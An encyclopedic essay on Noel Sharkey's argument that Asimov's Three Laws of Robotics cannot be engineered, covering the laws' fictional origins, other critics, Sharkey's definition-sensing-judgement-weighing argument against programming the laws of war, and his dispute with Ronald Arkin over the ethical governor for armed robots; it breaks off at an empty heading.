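# Noel Sharkey's case that Asimov's Three Laws are fiction, not engineering

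## The Three Laws and what Sharkey said about them

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules that the American writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) invented for the robots in his science fiction. A robot under the laws may not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself, in that order of importance. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics at the University of Sheffield in England, began to argue in 2007 that policymakers and armed forces were taking their idea of robots from science fiction. His complaint rested on the technical point that giving a machine a rule in ordinary words is not enough to restrain it. He worried most about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human decision.

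### The laws in Asimov's fiction

Asimov credited the laws to a conversation in December 1940 with John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine Astounding Science-Fiction. Campbell's version was that Asimov already had them in mind and only needed to state them. The First Law appeared alone in the story "Liar!" in May 1941, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* dates the first formal statement of all three to "Runaround", in the issue of March 1942. They run as follows:

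1. First Law: "A robot may not injure a human being", nor may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. Second Law: a robot must obey the orders that human beings give it, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. Third Law: a robot must protect its own existence, so long as doing so conflicts with neither of the other two laws.

The exceptions in the Second and Third Laws put the three in order of priority. A robot refuses an order to strike somebody because the First Law outranks obedience, but it obeys an order to walk into a furnace because obedience outranks self-preservation. Asimov later added a "Zeroth Law" above the other three, to protect humanity as a whole. In the novel *Foundation and Earth*, one of his robots concedes that in practice it could never decide what injures humanity.

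In "Runaround", the ranking of the laws fails to settle a conflict between them. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium. As The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be* recounts, a toxic gas near the selenium threatens to destroy the robot. Speedy retreats until the danger recedes, then turns back to follow the order, and ends up going round in circles. The ranking puts orders above self-protection, but in the story the laws act as pressures of varying strength. The engineers gave the order casually, and the manufacturer had strengthened self-protection in an expensive model, so the two pressures balance at a certain distance from the selenium. The men break the loop by putting themselves in danger, which triggers the First Law and overrides both pressures.

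Other stories explore other gaps in the laws. In "Little Lost Robot", robots keep destroying themselves trying to rescue workers from doses of radiation that are harmless to the workers, so engineers remove the clause about inaction from some of the robots. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. Asimov needed laws that sounded complete but weren't, because the gaps gave him his plots. His characters also point out that the English sentences are only a human rendering of laws that exist in a robot's brain as mathematics, which Asimov, as a novelist, never had to supply.

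Asimov nevertheless thought that real robots would follow the laws. He was tired of the stock plot in which a robot destroys its creator, and in a 1980 essay, quoted by Inside Science, he wrote that a robot should be "engineered to meet certain safety standards" like any other machine. He thought the laws only spelled out what people already expect of their tools. A tool should be safe to use, do its job and survive it unless the work or somebody's safety requires the tool's destruction. His examples included hammer handles and the circuit interrupter that cuts the power when current may be flowing through the user. In 1981 he said that when people asked whether the laws would govern real robots, his standard answer was that they were "the only way in which rational human beings can deal with robots", though he added sadly that human beings are not always rational.

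Asimov relied too heavily on the comparison with tools. The designer of a circuit interrupter decides in advance what counts as danger, so the device only has to measure a current. A robot under the First Law would have to recognise human beings and harm in any situation.

### South Korea's Robot Ethics Charter

In 2007 the Three Laws briefly looked as if they might become public policy. South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced in March that it would draw up a Robot Ethics Charter, and the press immediately linked it to Asimov. TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007) opened by suggesting that his vision of the future might become a reality. The New York Sun's *S. Korea Mulls Ethics Code For Robots* described his rules as the charter's likely model. On 9 May, Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots* (2007)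 reported that a task force of 12 scientists, doctors and psychologists was drafting the charter, that it would "likely follow" the Three Laws, and that the government planned to print it in elementary school textbooks.

Neither Reuters nor The New York Sun quoted an official who named Asimov as the model. Kim Dae-won, the Myongji University professor who headed the drafting team, described rather different aims to the news agency AFP, whose report Dawn ran as *S. Korea on way to becoming full-fledged robot producer*. The team wanted to keep humans in control of robots, prevent illegal use, protect the data robots collect and make sure people could identify and trace each machine. Kim also said military robots would need rules separate from the charter. South Korea had already unveiled a sentry robot with a machine gun, intended for the border with North Korea.

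South Korea's *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* later defined such a charter as a code of conduct for the people who develop, make and use robots, whereas Asimov's laws bind the robots themselves. But in the spring of 2007, newspapers reported that the government was about to adopt the Three Laws. Sharkey began discussing military robots in public that same year.

### Sharkey's remarks on science fiction

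Sharkey came to robot ethics from the technical side. Born in Belfast in 1948, he holds a doctorate in psychology and became known academically for his research on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. The British public knew him as head judge of the BBC television series *Robot Wars*. In *Moral and Legal Aspects of Military Robots*, Sharkey (2010) recalls that journalists started asking him about military robots, so he read all the US military plans he could get. The plans "set extreme alarm bells ringing" because of what he knew about the limits of AI. He did not claim to be a moral philosopher. The first task he set himself was to provide a "sanity check" on what the technology could do.

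Sharkey made this case in a Guardian article, "Robot wars are a reality", on 18 August 2007, and again in the winter 2008 newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British campaign group. In the newsletter article, *The grim reality of robots at war*, Sharkey (2008) wrote that policymakers' beliefs about AI seemed to belong to "the realms of science fiction and myth". His example was a US Navy document that proposed to settle the ethics of autonomous weapons by letting machines target machines and men target men. Sharkey replied that a robot could not pinpoint a weapon without also pinpointing the person using it, and could not even tell weapons from other objects. The myth he meant was therefore a belief about what robots can perceive and understand, and had little to do with any particular set of rules.

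Sharkey made the same distinction in a March 2008 interview with the journalist Ritwik Donde, published as *Robots are Stupid machines, Dumb machines*. He separated the AI already used in cars and refrigerators from the "mythological" AI of films and novels. He thought academic arguments that a machine could be conscious were dangerous, because they could lead policymakers to make policy for machines they wrongly believed to be intelligent.

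In December 2008, Sharkey put his case to scientists in the journal *Science*. *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics* (Sharkey, 2008) covered robots that mind children and the elderly as well as weapons, and did not mention Asimov. On weapons, Sharkey appealed to the laws of war, arguing that no computer system could tell combatants from innocents at close quarters. AFP's report, *I, Robot? Scientist calls for ethics rules for machines* (2008), did refer to Asimov's work, saying in a paraphrase that Sharkey shrugged off the doomsday scenarios of books such as *I, Robot*, the collection that contains "Runaround". Sharkey himself said that robots "do not think for themselves despite what science fiction tells us", and that he was concerned about how people used them.

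Sharkey made his best-known remark on the military at a briefing in London in August 2009. Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) reported him as saying that the trouble with the armed forces was their "strange view of AI based on science fiction". TechRadar's *Robotics Prof issues warning on military bots* has nearly the same sentence, linked to a complaint about how the US military discussed robot ethics. It also includes his estimate that a machine able to tell friend from foe was at least 50 years away.

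A few weeks later New Scientist published an interview with him, which World of Weird Things' *artificial intelligence gets a reality check* quotes at length. Sharkey said that he loved science fiction and found it inspirational, "but I treat it as fiction". This time he mentioned Asimov, partly in support of his own view. Asimov had said that when he began writing about robots, the only stories told about them were of robots taking over, and Sharkey thought the public appetite for such stories had not changed. Newspaper reporters used to phone him, and when he said he did not expect robots to take over the world, they thanked him and never printed what he had said.

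Sharkey made the same point later, in CNN's *So, how real are robots?* (2010). When an interviewer suggested in April 2010 that people think of robots as science fiction, he answered that the opposite was true and that "people watch science fiction and think how real robots are". He said real robots were more like washing machines. In *Killing Made Easy*, Sharkey (2012) said the Navy's idea of machines targeting machines belonged to "mythical artificial intelligence" rather than the real-world kind, and he saw the same myth in the background of the American roboticist Ronald Arkin's plan for a robot with an artificial conscience.

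These well-documented remarks concern science fiction in general. The more specific claim that the Three Laws are fiction, not engineering, summarizes Sharkey's position and should not be quoted as his words. It is a fair summary because a robot would need abilities that he says robots lack in order to follow the First Law. Journalists have also done much to link him to the laws. A New Statesman article, for example, opens with Asimov's rules and ends with Sharkey's comment that "I can't see ethical robots happening in my lifetime", but the reporter introduced the rules, and Sharkey's comment is about robots as moral agents.

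### Other critics of the laws

Other people who worked on robots also had doubts about the laws. Around 2006 a researcher at the University of Memphis emailed several of them to ask whether anyone could build the laws into a machine, and published the answers as *The 3 Laws of Robotics*. Maja Matarić of the University of Southern California replied that all roboticists knew the laws but that no robotics textbook included them. She wrote that safety software is complex and distributed and does not break down easily into a hierarchy of rules, although the spirit of the laws was "very much alive and well". Aaron Sloman of the University of Birmingham, in England, saw no reason why a robot as intelligent as a person, with as many friends and dependents, should be bound by ethical laws that do not bind people.

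Peter W. Singer, a specialist in military affairs then at the Brookings Institution, used the bluntest wording. In *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* (May 2009), he first objected that "the laws are fiction!", a plot device meant to go wrong. He recalled a story in which robots obey the laws to the letter but commit genocide because they recognise only one group of people as human. He also objected that nobody could build the laws. He quoted Rodney Brooks of iRobot, a company named after Asimov's book, who said "I can't build Asimov's laws in them", and the roboticist Daniel Wilson, who pointed out that the laws are in English and asked how anyone would program that.

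Singer gave most weight to a third objection, that much of the funding for robot research came from the military, which wanted machines that can kill, that ignore orders from the wrong people and that are expendable. A drone armed with a missile, for example, is not meant to keep humans from harm. The objection is decisive for weapons, but it doesn't settle whether a robot porter or nurse in a hospital should follow something like the First Law.

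Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and David Woods of Ohio State University addressed that wider question in the summer of 2009. They agreed that robots could not reliably recognise people or read their intentions, but their main complaint was that Asimov made the robot responsible for safety. In law a robot is a product, and after an accident people look for whoever built it, set it up or failed to stop it. Murphy and Woods therefore wrote three replacement laws.

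Murphy and Woods's first law applies to people, who may not deploy a robot unless the humans and the robot, as a working system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. In practice, this meant measures such as an onboard recorder, a formal safety plan and a robot that stops or returns home when it loses its signal. Murphy and Woods said this last feature was still not standard. One of their examples of the opposite attitude was a Carnegie Mellon University team that set out in 1995 to cross the United States in a self-driving car without all the necessary permissions. The authorities stopped the team in Kansas.

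Their second law requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles instead of simply obeying them. It might ignore a hacker, or ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the request. The third allows a robot enough independence to protect itself, as long as it can smoothly hand control to a person or another machine and still follows the first two laws. Murphy and Woods considered their laws more feasible than Asimov's, and the first plainly is, since a laboratory or an army could adopt it without any advance in AI. The second is harder because the robot has to work out who people are and what they are entitled to ask, which Murphy and Woods acknowledged would take significant research.

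## Why a rule in words is not a working constraint

Sharkey's case against the Three Laws depends on his technical argument about what it takes to make a machine act on an English sentence. It is no objection to the laws that Asimov made them up, because an idea that begins in fiction may still turn out to be buildable. Jules Verne sent men around the Moon in a novel about a century before Apollo 8 made the trip. Similarly, if a policymaker got a picture of robots from films, that wouldn't show that the picture is wrong.

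A computer can carry out any procedure that somebody can write in a programming language. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, whose title alludes to an Asimov story, Sharkey (2012) compared writing such a procedure to writing a knitting pattern or a recipe. Every element must be detailed enough for the computer to operate on. Programmers call such a description a specification. Sharkey argued that the laws of war do not contain one, and that even if they did, a robot would lack other necessary things. His argument has four steps: definition, sensing, judgement and weighing.

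### Definition

Sharkey's example is the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot", which appears in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (Sharkey, 2009) and *Killing Made Easy*. A programmer could write it in one line, since it is a condition followed by an action, a form that computers handle well. But that line depends on a test for "civilian", which somebody also has to write. Sharkey said the instruction would be fine "if and only if" there was a way to give the computer a clear definition of a civilian.

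Sharkey could not find a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could use in the laws of war. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 never define the term and, as he put it, require the use of common sense. Article 50 of the 1977 Protocol defines a civilian negatively, as anyone who does not belong to certain categories of combatant listed in two other articles. These categories include organised forces under a responsible command, militias whose members carry arms openly, and inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader. To turn this into code, a programmer would first have to define "responsible command" and "spontaneously".

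Under Article 50, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. A programmer could make a robot hold its fire unless it was sure that a person was not a civilian, but somebody would have to decide how sure it must be. The article gives no figure, and a robot with a 60% confidence threshold would behave very differently from one with a 99% threshold.

The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used different wording in its 2005 judgment against Pavle Strugar, which Case Matrix Network reproduces. It described civilians as people taking no active part in hostilities, including soldiers who had laid down their arms. A soldier who has just surrendered fits that description but is not a civilian under Article 50. Lawyers can accept the difference because other rules protect the soldier anyway. A program with a single test for "civilian" would give the wrong result unless its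 author had also accounted for those rules.

This step assumes that a person has to write the definition down, an assumption that systems trained on examples have since put in question.

### Sensing

A robot needs facts to apply even a perfect definition. The robots Sharkey knew had cameras, infrared and temperature sensors, sonar, lasers and ladar, which measures distance with laser light. He thought these might show that something was a human, or at least an animal, but not much else. Being a civilian is a legal status, which readings of heat and distance don't reveal. Sharkey accepted that robots might raise much the same problems as ordinary bombing if all enemy fighters wore clearly marked uniforms or, better still, radio tags, but insurgents wear neither.

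Two existing weapons illustrate the gap between what sensors detect and what counts as a lawful target. The Israeli Harpy loiters in the air until it detects a radar signal, checks it against a database and dives on the radar if it is not a friendly one. It cannot detect whether the radar belongs to an air-defence battery or sits on top of a school. The American BLU-108 releases four warheads that target hot objects of a certain height. These may be tanks on a battlefield, but in a town they would be buses and cars. Each weapon follows an exact rule that its sensors can support, but the rule is about radar signals or heat, so people have to make sure that it picks out lawful targets.

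In his best-known example, from a 2007 Guardian article, Sharkey imagined a robot killing a small girl because she pointed her ice cream at it, wanting to share. He was responding to the US Navy's idea of letting machines target machines. Better cameras would help a lot in this case, since a cone does not look much like a gun barrel. His example of children forced to carry empty rifles is harder, because shooting them would be wrong even if the robot's sensors correctly detected a rifle.

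Sharkey also pointed out that laboratory systems could recognise faces but did not work well on people moving in real time, and that British teenagers evaded surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. Those remarks describe the technology of about 2010. Technical progress can weaken the sensing step of the argument more than the other three.

### Judgement

In an April 2010 interview with CNN, Sharkey told a story about marines, without giving a date or place. They were aiming machine guns at insurgents in an alleyway when they noticed that the insurgents were carrying a coffin. The marines lowered their guns, took off their helmets, bowed their heads and let them pass. Sharkey said a robot with a rule to kill only insurgents would have fired. Its definition and sensors would have worked correctly, because the men really were insurgents.

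Sharkey argued against adding an exception for coffins because "then you're going to have every insurgent carrying a coffin". The exception depends on a sign that the robot can detect, and anyone who learns of it can fake the sign with a wooden box. The programmers could limit the exception to genuine funerals, but then the robot would have to recognise a genuine funeral, which is the kind of judgement the exception was meant to avoid. People can fall for the trick too, but marines who have been ambushed from behind a coffin will look harder at the next one, while a robot with a fixed rule will keep making the same mistake until somebody rewrites the rule.

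The story is weaker as an argument about law. Fighters carrying a coffin have not surrendered, so the marines could arguably have shot them lawfully, and a robot that fired might have broken no rule. The marines' restraint is good evidence that the rules leave out things people care about, but it doesn't show that a robot couldn't follow the rules.

Sharkey wrote that the moral problems in a war zone full of civilians could be infinite, "or at least run into extremely large numbers", so nobody could list all the exceptions to a rule in advance. He thought that knowing whom to kill required understanding other people's intentions and what they were likely to do next. He said humans understand one another in a way that machines cannot.

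Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, found a similar difficulty in the legal texts. In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), he contrasted them with a basic computer command that leaves nothing to interpret, such as an order to write 0 and move the tape right whenever the value is 1. The 1977 Protocol, however, requires armed forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" against civilian losses. This rule can be very restrictive or very loose, depending on how high the standard for "reasonable" is.

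Legal rules also depend on one another. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers have generally read as a ban on assassination, though few people would guess that from the sentence alone. In Schieman's most practical example, the Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry the red cross or red crescent. But in campaigns against insurgents, the rules of engagement have often allowed soldiers to fire on unmarked vehicles that seemed to be giving medical care, because such vehicles often also recovered weapons and intelligence after a fight. A soldier has to reconcile the treaty's purpose with the local order, with no guidance from either text. Schieman did not think such problems were beyond AI, and pointed out that nature had solved them in human beings.

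### Weighing

The last step concerns proportionality, the ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Sharkey divided it into an "easy" and a "hard" problem. The easy problem is choosing and directing a munition so that it does the least harm to bystanders. The US military already had software for this, called bugsplat. In Sharkey's example of an attack near a school with 200 children, the software might find a bomb that would kill 50 of them rather than all of them.

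The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. If software chooses a bomb that kills 50 children over one that would kill 200, that does not show that killing the 50 is acceptable. Sharkey distinguished this from the easy problem of choosing the less harmful weapon. He was replying to Ronald Arkin, the designer of the "ethical governor" for military robots, who had argued that robots could calculate proportionality better than humans. Sharkey thought Arkin's argument addressed only the easy problem.

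The easy problem is to choose, from the weapons that would destroy the target, the one expected to kill the fewest civilians. A computer can do this if the estimates are good, because it only has to compare deaths with deaths. The hard problem is to decide whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive relative to the expected military advantage, which has no agreed unit. Leaving military advantage out doesn't help, because the way to kill the fewest civilians would then always be to call off the attack.

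Sharkey wrote that the treaty's wording on excessive harm "is not a specification". He asked what metric could weigh the value of killing an insurgent against the lives of children. The military advantage is also uncertain, since the target may not be there. He cited a case, reported by the journalist Seymour Hersh, in which the CIA operators of a Predator drone mistook a man in Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden. Their missile killed three people, later reported to be local men looking for scrap metal. A program could multiply the advantage by the probability that the target is present, but it would still need a value for the advantage. An attack might even damage the military's own aims by turning the local population against it.

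Human commanders have no metric either. Sharkey wrote that they make such decisions almost daily and that their measure is ultimately subjective. He thought the extremes were clear, since nobody could justify wiping out a city to kill bin Laden. A programmer could therefore give a robot a limit on civilian deaths, which would be a real constraint. But a person would have to choose the number, and it would be the same for minor and major targets unless somebody also specified what each was worth. Sharkey wanted commanders to keep the decision because they have experience, are aware of the situation and can be held accountable for the result. He compared punishing a robot to threatening to break a washing machine's door off if it doesn't remove stains properly.

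### The First Law, taken word by word

Sharkey made this argument about the laws of war. Applied to Asimov's First Law, the same steps give mixed results.

"Human being" is the easiest term for a robot to apply, and much easier than "civilian". Whether something is human depends mainly on biology, and Sharkey accepted that sensors might be able to detect a human. The First Law protects both enemies and bystanders, so a robot would not have to tell them apart. It would still have to allow for people it could not see, such as someone behind a wall or under rubble.

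The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, but "injure" is hard to define. A surgeon cuts a patient, and a passer-by who drags a child out of the way of a car may leave bruises. If injury means any physical damage, the law would forbid a robot to do either. If it means damage that the benefits do not outweigh, the robot has to estimate the benefits and weigh them against the damage, which is as hard as judging proportionality in war. Hurt feelings may also count as injury. In Asimov's "Liar!", a robot that can read minds treats disappointment as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear and hurts them more in the end. Engineers usually avoid having to define the word by limiting something they can measure, such as the force a robot arm may exert, but this works only for the harms they have thought of.

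The First Law's "through inaction" clause causes the most trouble. The design theorist Richard Coyne asked how far into the future a robot would have to see, and how much information it would need, to be sure that a person was heading for harm. The clause has no limit of distance or time, so it covers a smoker who may fall ill in thirty years as well as a man about to step off a kerb. It also takes away the safest response to uncertainty, which is to do nothing. An autonomous weapon can hold its fire when it cannot classify a target, but a robot under the First Law may break the rule by standing still. If two people are drowning and the robot can reach only one, the ranking of the Three Laws does not help it choose, because both duties come from the First.

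### How much Sharkey claimed

Sharkey held three claims that are easy to confuse, with a different degree of confidence in each: that nobody can code such a rule at all, that nobody can code it reliably, and that a machine that followed it would still not be ethical.

Sharkey was usually cautious about whether the rule can be coded at all. He wrote in 2012 that he suspected human-level discrimination, with common sense and battlefield awareness, "may be computationally intractable", meaning it would take more computation than is practical. Sharkey and Lucy Suchman used almost the same words in *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013). In a footnote to the 2012 article, Sharkey added that as a scientist he could not rule out that "some black swan event could change my scepticism", but he did not think anyone should rely on one when innocent lives were at stake.

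Sharkey was firmer about proportionality. In *Killing Made Easy* he referred to "the impossibility of proportionality calculations", and in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems aka "killer robots"* (2018) he wrote that the comparison of civilian harm with military advantage "is not a quantitative measure". Better sensors would not change that. But human commanders also have to decide without a correct formula, so the lack of one doesn't show that a machine could never match a good commander's decisions.

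Reliability was his main technical claim, and he hedged it much less. He told Scientific American that he could "see no way" for autonomous robots to tell combatants from noncombatants. His 2018 statement is a little softer. In it, he cited expert meetings held in 2014 and expected discrimination to improve gradually but not to meet the legal standard in the foreseeable future. He also gave a reason that does not depend on sensor quality. Nobody can formally verify the programs of such weapons, he wrote, so their makers have to rely on tests, which leave a risk of unpredictable behaviour in unanticipated circumstances. A robot that classified people correctly nineteen times out of twenty would show that the rule could be coded, but this risk would remain.

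A 2018 post on CASTAC's anthropology blog separates contingent arguments against killer robots, which rest on the present state of technology, from intrinsic ones. Sharkey's doubts about reliability are contingent, but his claim about ethics would survive any technical advance. He asserted that even a robot with all the laws of war and a human ability to discriminate "could not be ethical in the same way as is an ethical human", because rules need interpretation. He compared such a robot to a thermostat. Suppose a care home owner saves money by turning down the heating until the residents get hypothermia, and the law then forces the owner to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. The people who required the thermostat made a moral decision, but nobody would call the device ethical.

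A robot could be unethical in Sharkey's sense, or simply outside ethics, and still comply with a rule, just as a thermostat keeps residents warm. Sharkey agreed that the laws of war do not require machines to be ethical, only that people use them with restraint, and he thought safety constraints on armed robots could be valuable. Schieman had some sympathy for settling for compliance, but he worried about machines that learn it from examples. Such a machine might learn something very close to the ban on targeting civilians without learning the ban itself, and nobody could look inside it to check.

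## Arkin's ethical governor and Sharkey's objections

Sharkey's main opponent was Ronald Arkin, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology. With money from the US Army Research Office, Arkin designed software to keep an armed robot within the laws of war. By 2009 his group had a prototype running in simulation.

### Arkin's motive and his view of the Three Laws

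Arkin began with the conduct of human soldiers. In November 2006 the US Army's Surgeon General's Office reported on a survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, and its findings about their battlefield ethics disconcerted him. He cited the survey in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* when he wrote that a significant number of soldiers could not keep strictly to the laws of war under modern conditions. He listed causes of war crimes that included revenge for heavy losses, poor training, unclear orders and pressure to produce a high body count.

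Arkin argued that autonomous robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though never perfectly. A robot feels no fear or anger, and because it does not need to protect itself, it can hold its fire until it is sure of a target. It may one day have better sensors than a person and combine reports from more sources. Arkin also thought robots could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He cited the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working beside soldiers could also report their violations, and its presence might restrain them.

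Some of these benefits do not require a robot that chooses its own targets. The operator of a remotely controlled robot is also out of danger and does not need to rush, and an unarmed robot with a camera could report war crimes. Arkin pointed out, however, that abuses with drones happen even when a human operator is directly in charge.

Sharkey objected that unethical behaviour by some soldiers does not show that robots would behave better. He wanted the money spent on finding out where soldiers' moral reasoning fails, and on better training and monitoring. He was right about the logic, since the survey sets a standard for robots to beat but is no evidence that they can beat it.

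Arkin discussed the Three Laws in a 2007 technical report, which lemonodor's blog post *Ethics in Lethal Robots* (2008) quotes at length. He credited the laws with bringing many issues in robot ethics to light, but called them "at best a strawman to bootstrap the ethical debate". He saw no practical use for them outside fiction, and agreed with the philosopher Susan Anderson, who had rejected them as a basis for machine ethics. His disagreement with Sharkey was therefore about whether programmers could turn the laws of war into constraints that work, not about Asimov's laws.

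### How the governor works

Arkin named the ethical governor after James Watt's governor, a mechanical device that kept a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the software that selects the robot's next action and the hardware that carries it out. Whenever the selected action is lethal, the governor checks it against a set of constraints. It lets a permitted action through and replaces a forbidden one with the "null response", meaning the robot does not fire.

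Each constraint has an English description for human readers and a logical condition for the computer. One constraint protects cultural property such as religious buildings and historic monuments. Its condition, "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", forbids an attack if the robot has identified the target and the target is close to a landmark. A programmer has replaced a broad legal duty with a test of distance, and somebody has to set that distance.

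Constraints are either prohibitions, which come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, or obligations, which come from the rules of engagement and state when the robot must attack. The governor stores the laws of war in long-term memory, which nobody can change without two-key permission, and the rules for a particular mission in short-term memory. Each constraint has an on-off switch, and the design lets operators override constraints.

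A proposed attack has to pass these tests in order:

1. A person has authorised lethal force and assumed responsibility, and there is a military need for the attack.
2. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty. The perception system supplies a certainty value, and people set the required threshold before the mission.
3. No active prohibition applies.
4. At least one active obligation applies.
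5. The software can find a weapon and a release position that keep the expected collateral damage within a limit.

If the attack fails any test, the robot does not fire. When a constraint blocks the attack, the governor also reports which one to the robot's planning software, so that the robot or a human commander can look for another course of action. The design includes a warning to the operator about the possible violation.

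In Arkin's governor, prohibitions outrank obligations, much as Asimov's First Law outranks the Second. But the governor has no equivalent of the First Law's "through inaction" clause, so doing nothing is always allowed.

### A test with a convoy, a hospital and a taxi

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for planning robot missions. In one scenario, a simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs patrolled an area containing two permitted "kill zones". For the test, the drone's control software proposed an attack on every enemy target it identified, so only the governor could block an attack.

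The drone found an enemy convoy in the second zone, with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The governor found that no prohibition applied to the convoy itself, but that the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" did. It then had to find a proportionate way to attack.

The group had given each weapon hypothetical statistics. A Hellfire had a 20% chance of destroying a small convoy, and a GBU-12 had a 90% chance. The GBU-12 would damage buildings within 500 feet and could harm noncombatants within 2,000 feet. The group had also rated the military need to destroy the convoy at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. A table of limits, also hypothetical, allowed the robot to cause no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5.

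The software searched for a place to drop the bomb that would spare both the hospital and the apartment building. It rejected one position because the blast would have damaged the hospital. It finally found a position that would leave both buildings intact but might kill the people in the taxi. The governor approved the attack because the table allowed low collateral damage for a target of that importance.

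The simulation showed that the program could apply its constraints correctly to the information it received, which included a target already identified as an enemy convoy, the location of the hospital and the effects of each weapon. The software calculated the expected harm, but people had already answered Sharkey's hard proportionality problem by setting out in the table how much harm was acceptable.

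Another scenario resembles Sharkey's story of the marines who let insurgents pass with a coffin. The drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, and its control software proposed an attack. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. The outcome was the same as in Sharkey's story, but only because of the location. The constraint would not have protected the same men carrying the coffin down an ordinary street.

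### The guilt rule

The governor examines an attack before it happens. Arkin's companion component, the ethical adaptor, changes the robot's behaviour after an attack has done more damage than expected. As Arkin, in *Moral Emotions for Robots*, explains, it uses a mathematical model of guilt that the researchers Smits and De Boeck published in 2003. The robot's guilt is a single number, which rises with each violation. Sharkey quotes the rule that acts on it:

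IF Vguilt > Maxguilt THEN Pl-ethical = ∅

Vguilt is the current amount of guilt, and Maxguilt is a fixed limit. Pl-ethical is the set of lethal actions the robot may take. Once guilt exceeds the limit, this set becomes empty (∅), and the governor blocks all lethal actions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that guilt starts at 0 and the limit is 10. An attack damages a house that the software expected to spare, which adds 4. A second attack injures several bystanders and adds 5. The total is now 9, so under this rule alone the robot can still use all its weapons. A third mistake adds 3, which brings the total to 12, and the robot can no longer fire.

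A rule like this could stop a faulty robot from repeating its mistakes indefinitely, but it cannot prevent the first few. It also works only if the robot receives information about the harm it has done, and Sharkey noted that the robot relied on human input for this. Arkin reported only simulation results for the adaptor.

### Dependence on perception

Sharkey's main technical objection was that the governor had no direct access to the world. He called it a "back-end system" that relied on information from other systems "yet 'to be developed'". It could not itself distinguish between a combatant and a civilian, or between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank". Sharkey thought Arkin had discussed distinction and proportionality without researching either, and had only suggested that machines would one day be able to handle them.

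The perception system might mistake a school bus for a troop carrier. If the mission requires 95% certainty and the system reports 60%, the governor will block the attack. If the system reports 98%, the bus will pass the identification test, and the remaining constraints will treat it as a military vehicle. The governor therefore cannot protect people from mistakes that the perception system reports with high confidence.

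Arkin largely accepted this. His group described as a major assumption of the research that targets could be identified accurately, with a reliable measure of uncertainty. He said the work was far from a solution an army could use and called it "baby-steps". Identifying targets, and recognising people who were wounded or had surrendered, remained among the "profound technological challenges". But he saw no fundamental scientific barrier to overcoming them, and he complained that merely saying such systems were impossible did not make it so.

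In a paper published by the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), Arkin also acknowledged that ethical rules are abstract, have imprecise conditions and often conflict. These difficulties are close to those in Sharkey's argument about definitions. Arkin wrote that the use of ethical software in battle was "likely a decade or two away", which would mean between 2027 and 2037.

Sharkey overstated his case in places. He wrote that the governor had no inference engine, but the prototype used a logic interpreter to work out which constraints applied. He also wrote that it had no method for resolving conflicts between laws in novel situations, but when a prohibition conflicted with an obligation, the prohibition always took priority. However, the governor had no way to recognise that a rule fitted a new situation badly, and that was the more important part of his objection.

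### The words "guilt" and "humane"

Sharkey also objected to the names Arkin gave to parts of his software, calling them "wishful mnemonics", a term he borrowed from Drew McDermott, a professor of AI at Yale University. McDermott had warned that researchers who label part of a program "UNDERSTAND" are describing what they hope it does, and may mislead others and themselves. He suggested using a meaningless label such as "G0034" instead, then seeing whether anyone was still convinced the program understood.

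Sharkey applied the warning to "guilt". A person who feels guilty knows that they had a responsibility and failed in it, whereas Arkin's robot disables its weapons when a number reaches a certain level. Sharkey extended his thermostat comparison to this cut-off and suggested the more neutral name "weapons disabler". He raised the same objection to Arkin's claim that a robot could be more "humane" than a soldier and could show compassion by following the laws of war. Sharkey wrote that his refrigerator was compassionate by that standard, because it had never stopped his children from taking food.

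He thought the language was dangerous because lawmakers and generals might believe that a technical solution to the moral problems was close. In July 2012, a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, similarly warned that treating unmanned systems as if they could reason about morality distracted from designing appropriate rules of engagement.

Arkin never claimed that his robots were moral agents, and by "autonomous" he did not mean that they had free will. He argued that a robot did not need a human's full moral faculties to obey the laws of war more reliably than humans do, especially in narrow situations. This is a good reply about performance, since a mechanism that disables a robot's weapons stops the same attacks whether or not anyone calls it guilt. Sharkey himself thought that safety constraints on armed robots could be valuable, but Arkin's reply does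 not justify calling the machine humane.

McDermott's test also exposes a problem with the more ordinary-looking label "TargetDiscriminated". If it were renamed "G0034", nobody could tell from the rule that the robot had identified a lawful target. They would have to ask which program sets G0034 to true and how often that program is wrong, which is again the question about perception.

### Responsibility for a wrongful attack

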